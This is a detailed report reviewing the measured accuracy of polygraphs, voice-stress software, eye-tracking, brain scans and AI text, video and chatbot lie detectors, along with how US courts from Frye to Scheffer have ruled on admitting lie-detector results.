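1. Police turn to the polygraph mostly when they have little other evidence, so a case may never be solved without a confession.
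2. If a suspect fails, the examiner interrogates that person, and some of those who are guilty confess.
3. If a guilty suspect passes, there is usually no confession, and the error never comes to light.
4. If an innocent suspect fails, police tend to stop testing the others. The real culprit doesn't confess, so nothing clears the innocent person.
5. Researchers later collect the cases that ended in a confession. Most of the examiner's mistakes are missing from them.

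The National Research Council worked through an example with 300 guilty suspects, of whom 200 fail the test and 100 pass, so the true sensitivity is 67%. If 30% of those who fail confess, but only 10% of those who pass, there are 60 confessions from people who failed and 10 from people who passed. A researcher who studies only these 70 people will report a sensitivity of 60 out of 70, or 86%.

If a study counts only people who confessed as guilty, its measured sensitivity will be *sk* / (*sk* + 1 − *s*), where *s* is the true sensitivity and *k* is how many times as likely a guilty person is to confess after failing the test as after passing it. When *k* is 3, a test that catches half of the guilty by chance appears to catch 75%. If nobody confesses after passing, the measured sensitivity is 100% whatever the true figure.

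Having a second examiner score the charts without knowing the outcome doesn't correct this selection bias. Scorers often agree closely. In one set of 267 Canadian police charts, the correlation between the original and blind scores was 0.93. So the second examiner will mostly repeat the first one's decisions, and the selection has already removed the cases where those decisions were wrong.

Christopher Patrick and William Iacono tried to avoid the problem in a 1991 study with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. They picked cases in which nobody had confessed after the polygraph, then searched the files for later confessions. The test correctly classified only 57% of the suspects whom those confessions cleared. Patrick and Iacono couldn't estimate its accuracy on guilty suspects, because police had generally stopped investigating once someone failed.

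The 57% figure may be too low because the study left out cases in which the test correctly cleared an innocent suspect and the next suspect failed and confessed. Still, the study shows how much the estimate can depend on which cases a researcher picks. Gougler and colleagues acknowledge this bias. One study in their survey used only cases confirmed by confession and reported near-perfect accuracy.

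### The defenders' reply

Polygraph researchers have used real cases to test the argument that confessions select for unusually clear charts. Krapohl, Shull and Ryan (2002), in *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?*, reviewed 3,349 polygraph examinations by US Army criminal investigators. They compared guilty suspects who had confessed with those whom investigators had caught by other means, and found no significant difference in how well the polygraph detected them. If the argument were correct, the suspects who confessed should have been easier to detect.

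This is evidence against one version of the criticism. But the study could not include guilty suspects who passed the test and were never caught. Investigators may also have looked harder for other evidence against people who had failed it.

Honts and colleagues point to laboratory experiments, which don't rely on confessions because the researchers decide who is guilty. The average correlation was 0.64 in experiments and 0.76 in field studies. They attribute the higher field figure to motivation, since real suspects have more at stake, but selecting cases by confession would also make field studies look better than experiments. Among the experiments, offering participants an incentive made no statistically significant difference.

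They also note that in 42 peer-reviewed field studies, false positives were always fewer than correctly detected liars. If Iacono is right, field studies would show this pattern anyway, because false positives are the cases most likely to be missing from them. The experiments are better evidence. They make it very unlikely that the polygraph works no better than chance, but they don't show how many innocent people fail the test when they could go to prison.

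Paired testing, which the Israeli polygraph researcher Avital Ginton used, is the most promising way to estimate accuracy without confessions. Researchers test two people whose accounts contradict each other, so that one of them must be lying. If both pass or both fail, the test has made a mistake, even though nobody knows who lied. Suppose each result is right with probability *p* and errors are independent. The two results will then be opposite with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 82% for a test that is right 90% of the time and 50% for a coin toss. Researchers can therefore estimate the test's accuracy from the share of pairs with opposite results.

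According to Honts and colleagues, two paired-testing studies produced correlations of 0.80 and 0.72, against a simple average of 0.71 for all field studies. These results would be strong evidence if the errors were independent. But an examiner who knows that the first person failed has a reason to expect the second to pass, and that expectation would produce opposite results even from a poor test. Ben-Shakhar and Iacono rejected Ginton's defence of the method in *Fallacies in the estimation of the validity of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test* (2021).

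Defence lawyers often offer courts the result of a test that their client took privately. If the client fails, the lawyer can keep the result secret. Iacono notes that no field study has measured the accuracy of such tests, and argues that guilty people are more likely to pass when failing has no consequences for them. Experiments without incentives still found a correlation of 0.61, so the lack of fear doesn't make the test useless. But a judge who sees only the passes still needs to know how many tests the client took.

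An agency's decision rules can also raise the rate of false accusations far above the published averages. According to Honts and colleagues, an FBI polygraph supervisor testified in court that the bureau concentrated on not missing liars and treated inconclusive results as signs of deception. Honts estimated from government data that 83% of innocent people tested under this policy would be interrogated. People taking the test can also lower its accuracy by using countermeasures.

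### Security screening

The evidence is much thinner for screening, where the examiner asks general questions about a person's past. The National Research Council found only one study of real screening, which covered 769 applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. The area under the curve was 0.81, but the study did not meet the council's minimum standards. *A Comparative Analysis of Polygraph with other Screening and Diagnostic Tools* (Crewson, 2003) put the polygraph's sensitivity in field screening at 59%, compared with 79% for medical screening tests.

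The US Defense Department's polygraph institute obtained better results in a mock-espionage study of its Test of Espionage and Sabotage, with a sensitivity of about 85% and a false positive rate of about 22%. But when truthful participants failed, examiners questioned them further to look for an innocent explanation. If they found one, the researchers could remove that person from the study. Nobody looked for similar explanations when guilty participants failed, so the actual false positive rate was probably higher.

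In mock screening, examiners who correctly identified a liar often couldn't tell which question the person had lied about. This matters because agencies defend screening as a way to decide what to investigate. An employee hiding contact with a foreign spy might fail on a question about computer security, admit to something minor, and satisfy the examiner. The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph's accuracy was "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening" by federal agencies.

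### What automated scoring changes

Scoring rules can replace an examiner's judgment of the charts. The system that Krapohl and colleagues used measures the length of the breathing trace, the size of the skin response and the change in blood volume. Software can apply such rules and combine the measurements into a score.

A fixed program always gives the same chart the same score, so two agencies that use the same program and cutoff will reach the same decision. The program also keeps the examiner's opinion of the suspect out of the scoring. In one experiment that the National Research Council reviewed, examiners' expectations affected how they scored charts that others had found inconclusive, but not how they scored clearer charts.

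These improvements are useful but don't address the main sources of error. The program still can't distinguish fear from guilt, and an examiner usually conducts the interview and chooses the questions. In 2003 the National Research Council thought computer scoring might eventually improve accuracy by using more of the recorded data, but found that it had not yet done so in research or practice. In 2022 the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* published a survey of scoring algorithms and a field assessment of software that presents the test questions automatically.

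Machine learning adds a further risk, because a model must be trained on charts from people known to have lied or told the truth. If that was established by confession, the model learns mainly from charts that the original examiner read correctly. Testing it on similar cases measures how well it imitates examiners, and it could score 95% without identifying liars any better than they do. A buyer should therefore ask how the developer established the truth in both the training and the test cases.

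### Voice-stress software

Voice-stress programs have had an unusually good field test, because the researchers could check people's answers against laboratory tests of their urine. In *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting*, Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues (2007) asked 319 recently arrested men in an Oklahoma jail about marijuana use in the past 30 days and use of four harder drugs in the past 72 hours. The US Justice Department paid for the study, and the vendors approved the questions and test formats.

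The researchers tested two programs, Layered Voice Analysis (LVA) and the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA). Averaged over the five drugs, LVA flagged 21% of lies and 5% of truthful answers. CVSA flagged 8% of lies and 10% of truthful answers. The National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008) described the programs as no better than flipping a coin. A vendor could still have advertised an average accuracy of 85%, because most answers were true and the programs rated most answers truthful.

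These averages are rough because very few people lied about some of the drugs. When all the answers are pooled, the researchers' operators flagged about 18% of lies and 8% of truthful answers, which looks slightly better than chance. But the vendors' experts, who interpreted the output independently, did worse than chance. The CVSA expert flagged 19% of lies and 27% of truthful answers, and made no decision on about half of the output. The LVA experts flagged 4% of lies and 7% of truthful answers. These experts were the vendors' own trainers, so poor training is an unlikely explanation for their results.

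Discover's *More Bad News for Voice Lie Detection* reports that a 2013 study of LVA in actual police questioning also gave discouraging results. This is relevant because a vendor might object that research interviews are less stressful than interrogations.

The software may still have made people more honest. In the study, 14% of the drug users lied about their recent use, compared with 40% in an earlier survey at the same jail without the software. Damphousse and colleagues attribute the difference to the arrestees' belief that a computer would catch them. However, the earlier survey was longer and questioned different people, so the software may not explain the whole difference.

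### EyeDetect

Converus has advertised an accuracy of about 86% for EyeDetect, close to what its developers found in the laboratory. In *Lyin' Eyes* (2012), Anne Cook, John Kircher and colleagues at the University of Utah had some volunteers commit a mock crime while others only learned about it. A formula combining pupil size and reading behaviour on an eye-tracking questionnaire classified 85% of the volunteers correctly.

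Critics object that most of the data come from this one laboratory. Cook, Kircher and two of their 2012 co-authors also worked on another study of the test, listed in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2019). Replications by researchers unconnected to the developers or Converus are hard to find. Reading behaviour could well differ for people with less schooling or a different first language, so an employer or police force should treat 85% as a laboratory result that still needs independent confirmation.

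### Brain scans

Many brain-imaging studies report that some regions are more active on average when people lie. Even a real average difference can be of little use for judging whether one person is lying. Suppose liars score half a standard deviation higher than truthful people on some measure of brain activity. With 100 people in each group, this difference would easily be statistically significant, but the groups would overlap so much that a cutoff halfway between their averages would classify only about 60% of people correctly. Classifying 90% correctly would require the averages to be about 2.6 standard deviations apart.

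Some researchers have tried to classify individuals. In a 2005 study, Andrew Kozel and colleagues told volunteers to take either a ring or a watch and then deny having taken either. They used fMRI scans to identify which denial was the lie, and were correct for 28 of 31 people. But every volunteer lied about one of the objects, so the study could not measure how often the method would misclassify a truthful person as lying.

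Kozel's team included innocent people in a 2009 mock-sabotage study. One co-author was from Cephos, a company that marketed fMRI lie detection. The scans flagged all nine guilty participants, but also 10 of the 15 innocent ones. The sample was small, but a false positive rate anywhere near 67% would make the method useless as evidence of guilt. A pass might be more informative, though nine guilty people are too few to show that liars rarely pass.

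Brain-wave tests usually look for recognition of crime details, so they have the same limitation as other concealed information tests.

### The results side by side

The table cannot be used to rank the tools because the studies differ too much in design. A dash means the study gives no usable figure.

| Tool and use | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Type of study | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
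| Polygraph, single incident | 88% | 16% | Pooled laboratory and field studies; authors call the pooling suspect | Honts and colleagues, including two working examiners |
| Polygraph, single incident | 43–100% | About 10% | Range across laboratory studies | National Research Council, reviewing others' work |
| Polygraph, police suspects | – | Up to 43% | Field cases with later confessions | Patrick and Iacono, with Canadian police |
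| Polygraph, security screening | 85% | 22%, probably too low | Mock espionage | US Defense Department's polygraph institute |
| LVA voice software | 21% | 5% | Jail interviews checked by urine test | Damphousse and colleagues, with Justice Department funding |
| CVSA voice software | 8% | 10% | Jail interviews checked by urine test | Damphousse and colleagues, with Justice Department funding |
| Eye-tracking test | 85% correct overall | – | Mock crime | The test's developers at the University of Utah |
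| fMRI | 100% (9 of 9) | 67% (10 of 15) | Mock sabotage | Kozel and colleagues, with a co-author from the vendor |

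## Measured accuracy of AI systems that judge text and video

Software that judges a person's words has much more research behind it than eye-tracking tests or brain scans do. In October 2026, Loconte and colleagues published a review of 25 years of this work, covering 289 research reports and 6,136 models. They could pool the results of 3,653 models, and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%) when half the statements are lies.

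The interval is narrow because it describes an average over thousands of models. Individual results varied widely. Based on the review's variance estimates, a new model tested on a new dataset could plausibly score anywhere from about 33% to 95%, so a vendor can't reasonably quote the review's 74% as its product's expected accuracy.

The average also comes largely from tasks that don't matter to courts or police. Half of the reports dealt with fake reviews (120) or spam messages (24), and only 46 with people's accounts of past events. Most examined stories that people had made up entirely. Just five dealt specifically with embedded lies, where a mostly true account contains a false part, although people often lie this way.

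Lies may be harder to detect in interviews than in written reviews. The review's statistical model predicts an accuracy of 62% for offline experiments, which include laboratory studies and face-to-face interviews, compared with 80.5% for online experiments. Loconte and colleagues suggest that online studies do better because they can collect more training data. The 62% estimate is imprecise (its interval runs from 45% to 76%), but it is more relevant than the headline average to a police force buying such a system.

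### How to read a validation study

To interpret an accuracy figure, a reader first needs to know how the researchers determined who was lying. Only 36 of the 289 reports (12.46%) used ground truth that was both clear and verifiable, for example by having people describe an object that the researchers could also see. In another 110, researchers told some participants to lie and others to tell the truth, but couldn't check whether they did. People sometimes add false details when asked for the truth, and often borrow from real memories when asked to lie.

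In 75 reports, the researchers inferred who was lying from indirect evidence, such as a court's decision or the impressions of human raters. Labels from human raters are especially weak because people are poor at spotting lies, so a model trained on them learns what people find suspicious.

Wrong labels can push measured accuracy in either direction. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time and 10% of the labels are wrong at random. Its measured accuracy will be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, because correct answers count as errors when the label is wrong. But if the raters labeled nervous people as liars, a tool that detects nervousness will match those labels and appear more accurate than it is.

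Loconte and colleagues tried to estimate how the method of labeling statements as true or false affects measured accuracy. Compared with verifiable labels, labels that relied on participants following instructions were associated with accuracy 5.7 percentage points higher, and labels inferred from plausible evidence, such as judges' decisions, with accuracy 5.2 points lower. These adjustments are rough. For the weakest labels, the same statistical model predicts an accuracy of 12.8%, which is implausible because reversing the software's answers would make 87.2% of them correct. Loconte and colleagues warn that they couldn't separate the effect of weak labels from the effect of the kind of data that came with them.

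Researchers usually train a model on part of a dataset and test it on the rest. This prevents the model from scoring well by memorising the answers, but both parts share the same quirks. The most popular dataset in the field, which 74 of the reports used, contains genuine hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and fake ones by paid online workers. A model can do well on it by telling travellers from paid writers, and testing it on held-out reviews won't reveal this.

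A test on data from a different source is much better at exposing such shortcuts, but researchers had run one for only 23.96% of the models. Predicted accuracy was 76.4% on a different dataset, compared with 81.1% for the usual method. This 4.7-point drop may understate the problem, because it is an average across different models and the new data may have resembled the old. Some studies found that accuracy fell to chance when the subject changed. For example, a model trained to detect false opinions failed on false statements about what people intended to do.

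The mix of true and false statements also matters, because percent correct is misleading when liars are rare. On the review's fitted curve, once more than about 82% of the statements have the same correct answer, the average model is less accurate than always giving that answer. Liars probably make up less than 18% of the people in most workplaces and airports.

Even a study that passes all these checks may have tested the wrong task. People who write hotel reviews, for example, choose their own words and face no follow-up questions, unlike suspects, asylum seekers or travellers at a border.

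### The courtroom videos

The best-known video dataset has several of these faults. *Deception Detection using Real-life Trial Data* (Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues, 2015) introduced the dataset, which contains 121 clips of 56 speakers, averaging 28 seconds each. The researchers wanted lies with serious consequences, which laboratory volunteers don't tell.

The researchers took most of the labels from the outcomes of cases. When a court found a defendant guilty, they labelled clips of the defendant denying the crime as deceptive, along with testimony in the defendant's favour. They labelled clips of other witnesses at the same trial as truthful, along with statements the police had verified and clips of people the courts later exonerated.

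A verdict is evidence of guilt, but it doesn't establish that a particular 28-second clip contains a lie. If a court wrongly convicted someone, the dataset labels that person's honest denial as a lie. The labels also largely follow the speaker's role, so a model could score well by distinguishing defendants from witnesses, or denials from descriptions. The exonerees' clips came from the website of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted prisoners, so a model might learn to recognise that site's videos. Using such a model in court would also be circular, because a model trained on verdicts would help produce new ones.

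Pérez-Rosas and colleagues had people code the speakers' facial expressions and gestures by hand, and fed these codes and the transcripts into two standard algorithms. Using all this information, one algorithm classified 75.2% of the clips correctly and the other 50.4%, no better than always answering "lie". With only 121 clips, the 75.2% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and the true margin is wider because many clips show the same person.

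The researchers tested each clip on a model trained on the other 120, which often included clips of the same speaker. *Deception Detection in Videos* (2017) notes that many people in the dataset are always lying or always truthful, so a model may be recognising faces rather than detecting lies. Keeping everyone in the test set out of the training set, as that study did, prevents this.

Separating the speakers still leaves a bias by sex. In *Can lies be faked?*, Camara, Maul and colleagues (2022) kept the 110 clips clear enough for video analysis. Of these, 35.3% of the women's clips were truthful, compared with 78.6% of the men's. From their figures, a program that called every woman a liar and every man truthful would get 77 of the 110 clips right, or 70%.

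In *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*, Mambreyan and Punskaya built a program that guessed the speaker's sex from video, then answered "lie" for women and "truth" for men. It was right 64.6% of the time, while a model trained on the truth and lie labels with the same video features was right 57.4% of the time. The trained model had a higher area under the ROC curve (0.69 against 0.59), so sex may not explain everything it learned. But when Mambreyan and Punskaya applied leading methods to an unbiased dataset, the results were no better than chance.

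Researchers have reported accuracies of 90% and above on a set of courtroom clips, and in one case 100%. Models trained on these clips have done much worse on other videos. When Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested them on three other sets, the best methods averaged about 58% to 60%.

*SVC 2025* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams received features from the courtroom clips and two laboratory datasets, and were asked to build models that would also work on other data. Twenty-one teams submitted results, and the winning model was 62.4% accurate. Its other published score implies that correctly identified lies made up about 15% of all test clips and correctly identified truths about 48%, so either the test contained few lies or the model missed many of them. The organisers note that the short timetable limited what the teams could try.

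| Who or what judged | Videos | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three people watching full clips, in the study by Pérez-Rosas and colleagues | Courtroom | 54–60% |
| "Women lie, men tell the truth", from the figures of Camara and colleagues | Courtroom | 70% |
| Best combined model of Pérez-Rosas and colleagues | Courtroom | 75% |
| Highest result listed by Camara and colleagues | Courtroom | 100% |
| Courtroom-trained models tested by Guo and colleagues | Three other sets | About 58–60% on average |
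| Winner of the competition run by Lin and colleagues | Competition test set | 62% |

In one contrary result, Camara and colleagues trained a network on clips from a television game in which celebrities bluff about a hidden object, and it classified the courtroom clips more accurately than it did the game clips. This might mean that trivial and serious lies share some visible signs. The evidence is weak, though, because the two datasets had only 93 and 110 videos, and adding the game clips to the courtroom training data lowered accuracy.

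### Is there a ceiling?

Loconte and colleagues argue that text analysis has reached its limit at 70% to 75% accuracy. Their main reason is that quite different methods perform about equally well. People who score statements by hand for features such as amount of detail are right about 70% of the time. Interviewers who make lying more mentally demanding are right about 71% of the time, compared with 56% for standard interviews.

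Newer methods have also improved accuracy only slightly. Replacing word counts and similar simple features with embeddings raised predicted accuracy by 1.5 points. Transformer models, a type of neural network that researchers usually retrain on labelled lies, did 3.5 points better than traditional statistical models, but large language models did 1.2 points worse. If truthful and false statements often look the same on the page, a better program can't separate them, so accuracy plausibly has a ceiling.

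But the pooled figure is an average over 25 years of good and bad models on easy and hard tasks, and some individual results are well above 75%, so it isn't a maximum. Any real limit would also depend on the task, since a false alibi with many checkable details gives a program more to analyze than a one-line denial. Some of the apparent limit could also come from wrong labels, as in the example of the 80% tool that scores 74%.

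The result for large language models is also weak evidence of a ceiling. Researchers mostly asked these models for a verdict without training them on lies, and the review covers work only up to the end of 2025. Loconte and colleagues propose training one large model on all the available deception data, which suggests they don't consider 75% a fixed limit. Their narrower claim, that the ceiling is unlikely to lift under "current research conventions", is easier to defend.

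The true accuracy on realistic lies could also be below 74%. The hotel reviews contain a shortcut that models can exploit, and the usual statistical tests for publication bias couldn't be run on the reviewed studies. A convincing test for a ceiling on accuracy would use verifiable labels and keep adding training data to see whether accuracy on independent statements levels off. Until someone runs such a test, a vendor's claim of 90% remains possible, but it needs much better evidence than most of these studies provide.

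A court or regulator that requires a simpler model, whose reasoning a defendant can examine, probably gives up only a few percentage points of accuracy.

### Language models as judges of honesty

Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested whether expert knowledge makes a chatbot more reliable at judging if a statement is a lie. They chose seven theories of deception and collected 50 academic works on them, many recommended by the theories' developers. For each statement, a program searched the works on one theory and gave the chatbot the six most relevant passages. In a comparison condition, the chatbot got a short description of the theory instead of the passages.

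GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash judged 700 statements from five published datasets, including hotel reviews, courtroom transcripts and interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. Each model judged every statement under every combination of theory and condition, for a total of 39,200 judgments. Accuracy was 54.5% with the passages and 54.6% without them.

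The choice of theory had a large effect on which way the models leaned. With truth-default theory, which holds that people are usually honest and usually believe each other, they called 88.1% of statements truthful. With the verifiability approach, which treats a lack of checkable details as suspicious, they called only 32.2% truthful. (Levine developed truth-default theory, but took no part in building the searchable collections or analysing the results.)

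If half of the statements were lies, as the design intended, these figures imply that the models using the verifiability approach flagged roughly 69% to 77% of the lies but also 59% to 67% of the truths. Using truth-default theory, they flagged at most about 21% of the lies and 11% of the truths. In effect, the theories raised or lowered the cutoff for calling a statement a lie without making the models much better at telling lies from truths. An agency could accidentally make the same change by rewriting its instructions to a chatbot.

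The material being judged also matters. On the cheating interviews, accuracy ranged from about 30% to 73% depending on the theory. Markowitz and Levine report that in their 2025 work, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash leaned towards "truthful" when judging videos of people talking about their friends, but strongly towards "lying" when judging videos of people being questioned about cheating. Telling the model to act as an FBI agent or an undergraduate made no meaningful difference. This is a concern for police forces, because their recordings would look much more like the videos of questioning.

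Earlier work by Markowitz and Jeffrey Hancock found the opposite bias in judgments of text. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard labelled almost everything truthful, even when the researchers worded the prompt to encourage suspicion. The models still had a substantial bias towards "truthful" when the prompt included the actual proportion of lies.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), Miah and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o. Accuracy reached nearly 80% on the courtroom data, according to Markowitz and Levine's summary, but was only slightly above chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. The models did better when they were first shown some labelled examples.

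The courtroom result may partly reflect information about the cases in the models' training data. The clips come from widely reported trials, and one transcript that Pérez-Rosas and colleagues print mentions "Laci's disappearance", which is enough to identify the case of Scott Peterson, whom a California jury convicted of murdering his wife Laci. A language model trained on coverage of the trial can label the clip correctly without detecting any sign of lying in the speaker's words, but it would not have this advantage with an unknown suspect.

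None of these experiments used the strongest models available in late 2026, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. A more capable model might be better at noticing when an account contradicts itself or conflicts with known facts. This would be useful, but it is closer to checking evidence than to judging honesty by someone's manner or style, and it would need its own validation.

### Languages and groups

There is little evidence on how accuracy differs between groups. English was the only language in 237 of the 289 reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed, and 11 others mixed languages. They cite research finding that some verbal signs of lying carry over from one subject to another within a language, but not from one language to another. An agency that interviews people in Arabic or Tigrinya therefore can't rely on a validation study in English. Machine translation wouldn't obviously solve this,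 since it replaces the speaker's own words.

Overall accuracy can also hide extreme differences between groups. The sex-only rule for the courtroom clips is right 70% of the time, but it flags every truthful woman as lying (a false positive rate of 100%) and no truthful man (0%). Mambreyan and Punskaya also found a sex bias in Bag-of-Lies, one of the laboratory datasets that the 2025 competition used for training. A real model trained on such data would be less extreme, but measuring how much less would require separate error rates for men and women.

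Some datasets make it possible to check whether error rates differ by race and sex. In the Miami University Deception Detection Database, 80 speakers (20 Black women, 20 Black men, 20 white women and 20 white men) each tell two truths and two lies. Because every group lies equally often, a model can't improve its accuracy by guessing from race or sex. But 20 people per group is too few to measure a false positive rate precisely, and the database covers only opinions about acquaintances.

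### How people compare

Unaided people distinguish lies from truths with about 54% accuracy when half the statements are lies, according to a 2006 review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo. Lin et al. and Camara et al. both use this figure as a benchmark. People tend to believe what others tell them, so they judge truths more accurately than lies. Police officers and other professionals are not much better than anyone else.

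If error rates are the same for lies and truths, people's 54% accuracy gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, compared with 2.9 for text software at 74.4%. Chatbots were much closer to people, with a likelihood ratio of 1.25. Across all of Markowitz and Levine's 2026 tests, the models flagged about 46% of lies and 37% of truths, assuming the tests contained equal numbers of each.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment with transcripts of interviews that included unexpected questions. Laypeople were right 54.7% of the time, experts 59.4%, and trained models 69.4% to 77.3%, depending on which features of the text the models used. This is good evidence that software can find patterns that people miss, at least when it has been trained on similar interviews. These results don't show whether people decide better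 when they see the software's verdict.

The 54% figure is a weak benchmark for official decisions, however, because it comes from experiments in which people judged a stranger from a short recording or statement alone. Markowitz and Levine point out that such experiments exclude evidence and confessions, which truth-default theory considers the two best ways to catch a lie. A detective can check an alibi against phone records, and a caseworker can ask for documents. An agency deciding whether to buy the software should compare it with staff who have time to make such checks.

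## How United States courts have ruled on lie-detector results

American judges have usually refused to let juries hear lie-detector results. They object that nobody knows how often the tests are wrong about real suspects, that experiments can't reproduce the pressure of a criminal case, and that juries should decide who is telling the truth. Almost all the rulings concern polygraphs, though a few concern brain scans or eye-tracking.

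### From Frye to Daubert

The first American legal standard for admitting scientific evidence came from a lie-detector case. James Frye was on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., and his lawyers wanted the jury to hear from William Marston, who had given Frye a blood-pressure test and believed his denial. The trial judge refused to allow the testimony, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in *Frye v. United States* (1923) because the method was not "sufficiently established to have gained general acceptance" in its field.

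Under the Frye test, a judge considers only whether experts in the field accept the science. The answer can depend on which experts the judge counts, because polygraph examiners accept the polygraph while psychologists who study bodily reactions are divided. For decades, most courts used the Frye test to exclude polygraph results.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a dispute over whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects, the US Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced the Frye test in federal courts. Judges now had to assess for themselves whether expert evidence was reliable. The Court suggested that they consider:

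- whether researchers can test the method, and have done so
- whether the method has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards for how people use it
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it

No single factor is decisive. Many states have adopted the Daubert test, while others still use Frye.

The federal requirements now appear in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which rule-makers amended in December 2023. The party offering an expert must show the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. This burden already existed, but some judges had been admitting doubtful testimony and leaving the jury to weigh its weaknesses, which the committee behind the amendment called a mistake.

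"More likely than not" describes how sure the judge must be that the method is reliable. It doesn't mean that a lie detector need only be right 51% of the time, and the rule sets no minimum accuracy. An unknown error rate on real suspects counts against the side that wants to use the test.

Rule 403 lets a judge exclude even reliable evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value. The word "substantially" favours admission, but polygraph results often fail this test too. According to *The Limits of the Polygraph*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, judges regularly cite the danger that polygraph evidence will intrude on the jury's role, confuse jurors or waste the court's time.

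### The five factors applied to the polygraph

In 2003 New Mexico's supreme court asked a trial judge, Richard Knowles, to examine whether polygraph evidence met the state's version of the Daubert test. After a seven-day hearing, Knowles concluded that it did not. In July 2004 the supreme court applied the same test to the same evidence and unanimously disagreed. Justice Pamela Minzner (2004) gave the court's reasons in *Lee v. Martinez* and attached Knowles's findings.

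Knowles objected that no theory explains why a polygraph should detect lies, and that no adequate field research had tested whether it does. Minzner answered that a method doesn't need a complete theory as long as researchers could prove it wrong. She thought the State had conceded that the polygraph met this standard when it cited studies in which the polygraph performed badly. She was right, but a method that had failed every test would also meet this standard.

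On peer review, Minzner asked only whether good journals had published polygraph research, and they had. Knowles had also considered what the published studies found, which did not increase his confidence in the results.

They disagreed most about the error rate. Minzner relied on the medians of 0.86 and 0.89 from the National Research Council's review and referred to "high accuracy rates", although neither figure is a percentage of correct answers. She accepted that laboratory results might not hold for real suspects and that research on drugs, countermeasures and examiners' expectations was limited, but she thought a jury could consider these weaknesses.

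Knowles considered laboratory studies too unlike real cases to establish an error rate. An experiment by William Iacono particularly impressed him. David Raskin, a psychologist and leading supporter of the polygraph, had reported 94% accuracy in a study of prisoners who stood to win a small reward for beating the test. Iacono tested prisoners from the same population but told them that unless enough of them passed, nobody would get paid and he would publish the names of those who failed. Accuracy fell to 72%. (Iacono then paid everyone and published no names.) A single experiment can't establish the error rate in criminal cases, but this one suggests that the stakes can greatly affect accuracy.

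On standards, Minzner pointed to New Mexico's rules for polygraph evidence and the American Polygraph Association's standards of practice. Knowles found these inadequate because examiners still chose their own comparison questions and ran the pre-test interview as they liked. Knowles also found that New Mexico did not require examiners to hold a licence, but Minzner quoted a statute that did.

Four surveys had asked scientists about the polygraph. In two, about 60% of psychophysiologists agreed that it was a useful diagnostic tool when considered with other information. In a third, by Iacono and David Lykken, only 36% thought that the comparison question test was based on sound psychological principles. These results are compatible, since a test can be useful without a sound theory behind it. The fourth survey, by Charles Honts, was favourable to the polygraph, but only 55 of 205 members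 of one society and 38 of 366 members of another replied. Honts and Iacono testified on opposite sides at Knowles's hearing.

Minzner concluded that scientists had neither generally accepted nor uniformly rejected the comparison question test, and gave this factor little weight. Under the Frye test, the same conclusion would have kept polygraph results out of court.

A court that applies the factors this way can exclude almost no method that researchers have studied and argued about. The 2023 amendment makes it harder for a federal judge to leave so many doubts to the jury, but it doesn't bind New Mexico's courts.

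### Why federal judges still exclude polygraphs

By Knowles's count, only two of the federal appeals circuits still banned polygraph evidence automatically in 2003. The rest generally let trial judges decide, and those judges nearly always excluded it. In *United States v. Cordoba* (1999), an appeals court upheld exclusion because the test had no known error rate for real-life examinations outside the laboratory, scientists disagreed about its theory, and no standards controlled its use.

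Other judges avoided the scientific dispute by using Rule 403. In *United States v. Waters* (1999), an appeals court held that a trial judge could exclude a polygraph result under Rule 403 without a Daubert hearing. The defendant had passed the test, which the prosecution had requested and given.

Two federal trial judges made exceptions in 1995. In *United States v. Galbreth*, a judge in New Mexico ruled that Raskin could testify about a test the defendant in a tax case had passed. Raskin and Honts scored the charts at around +30, where +6 or higher counts as truthful, but the government's expert found them inconclusive. Prosecutors dropped the case before the jury heard about the test.

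In *United States v. Crumby*, an Arizona judge allowed a defendant to mention that he had passed a lie-detector test only if the prosecution attacked his honesty and he also took a test given by the government. The jury could not hear the specific questions. These conditions prevented the defendant from relying solely on an examiner he had hired and stopped the expert from telling jurors that the defendant had truthfully denied the crime, but they also made the result much less useful to him.

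### Scheffer and the military ban

In 1998 the Supreme Court considered whether a defendant has a constitutional right to present a polygraph result. The defendant, Edward Scheffer, was an airman in California who worked as an informant on drug investigations. In April 1992 he gave a urine sample, then took a polygraph test before the laboratory reported the result. The Air Force examiner saw no deception when Scheffer denied using drugs since enlisting, but the urine contained methamphetamine.

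At his court-martial, Scheffer said that he had not knowingly taken the drug. The polygraph and urine results were consistent with this, since someone who had unknowingly swallowed a drug could sincerely deny using it. But they were also consistent with a drug user having beaten the polygraph.

The judge excluded Scheffer's polygraph result under Military Rule of Evidence 707, which the president had issued in 1991. The rule bans polygraph results, examiners' opinions and any mention that someone took, offered to take or refused a test. It applies even if both sides want to use the result. The court convicted Scheffer, but the military's highest appeals court ruled by three votes to two that the ban violated his right to present a defence.

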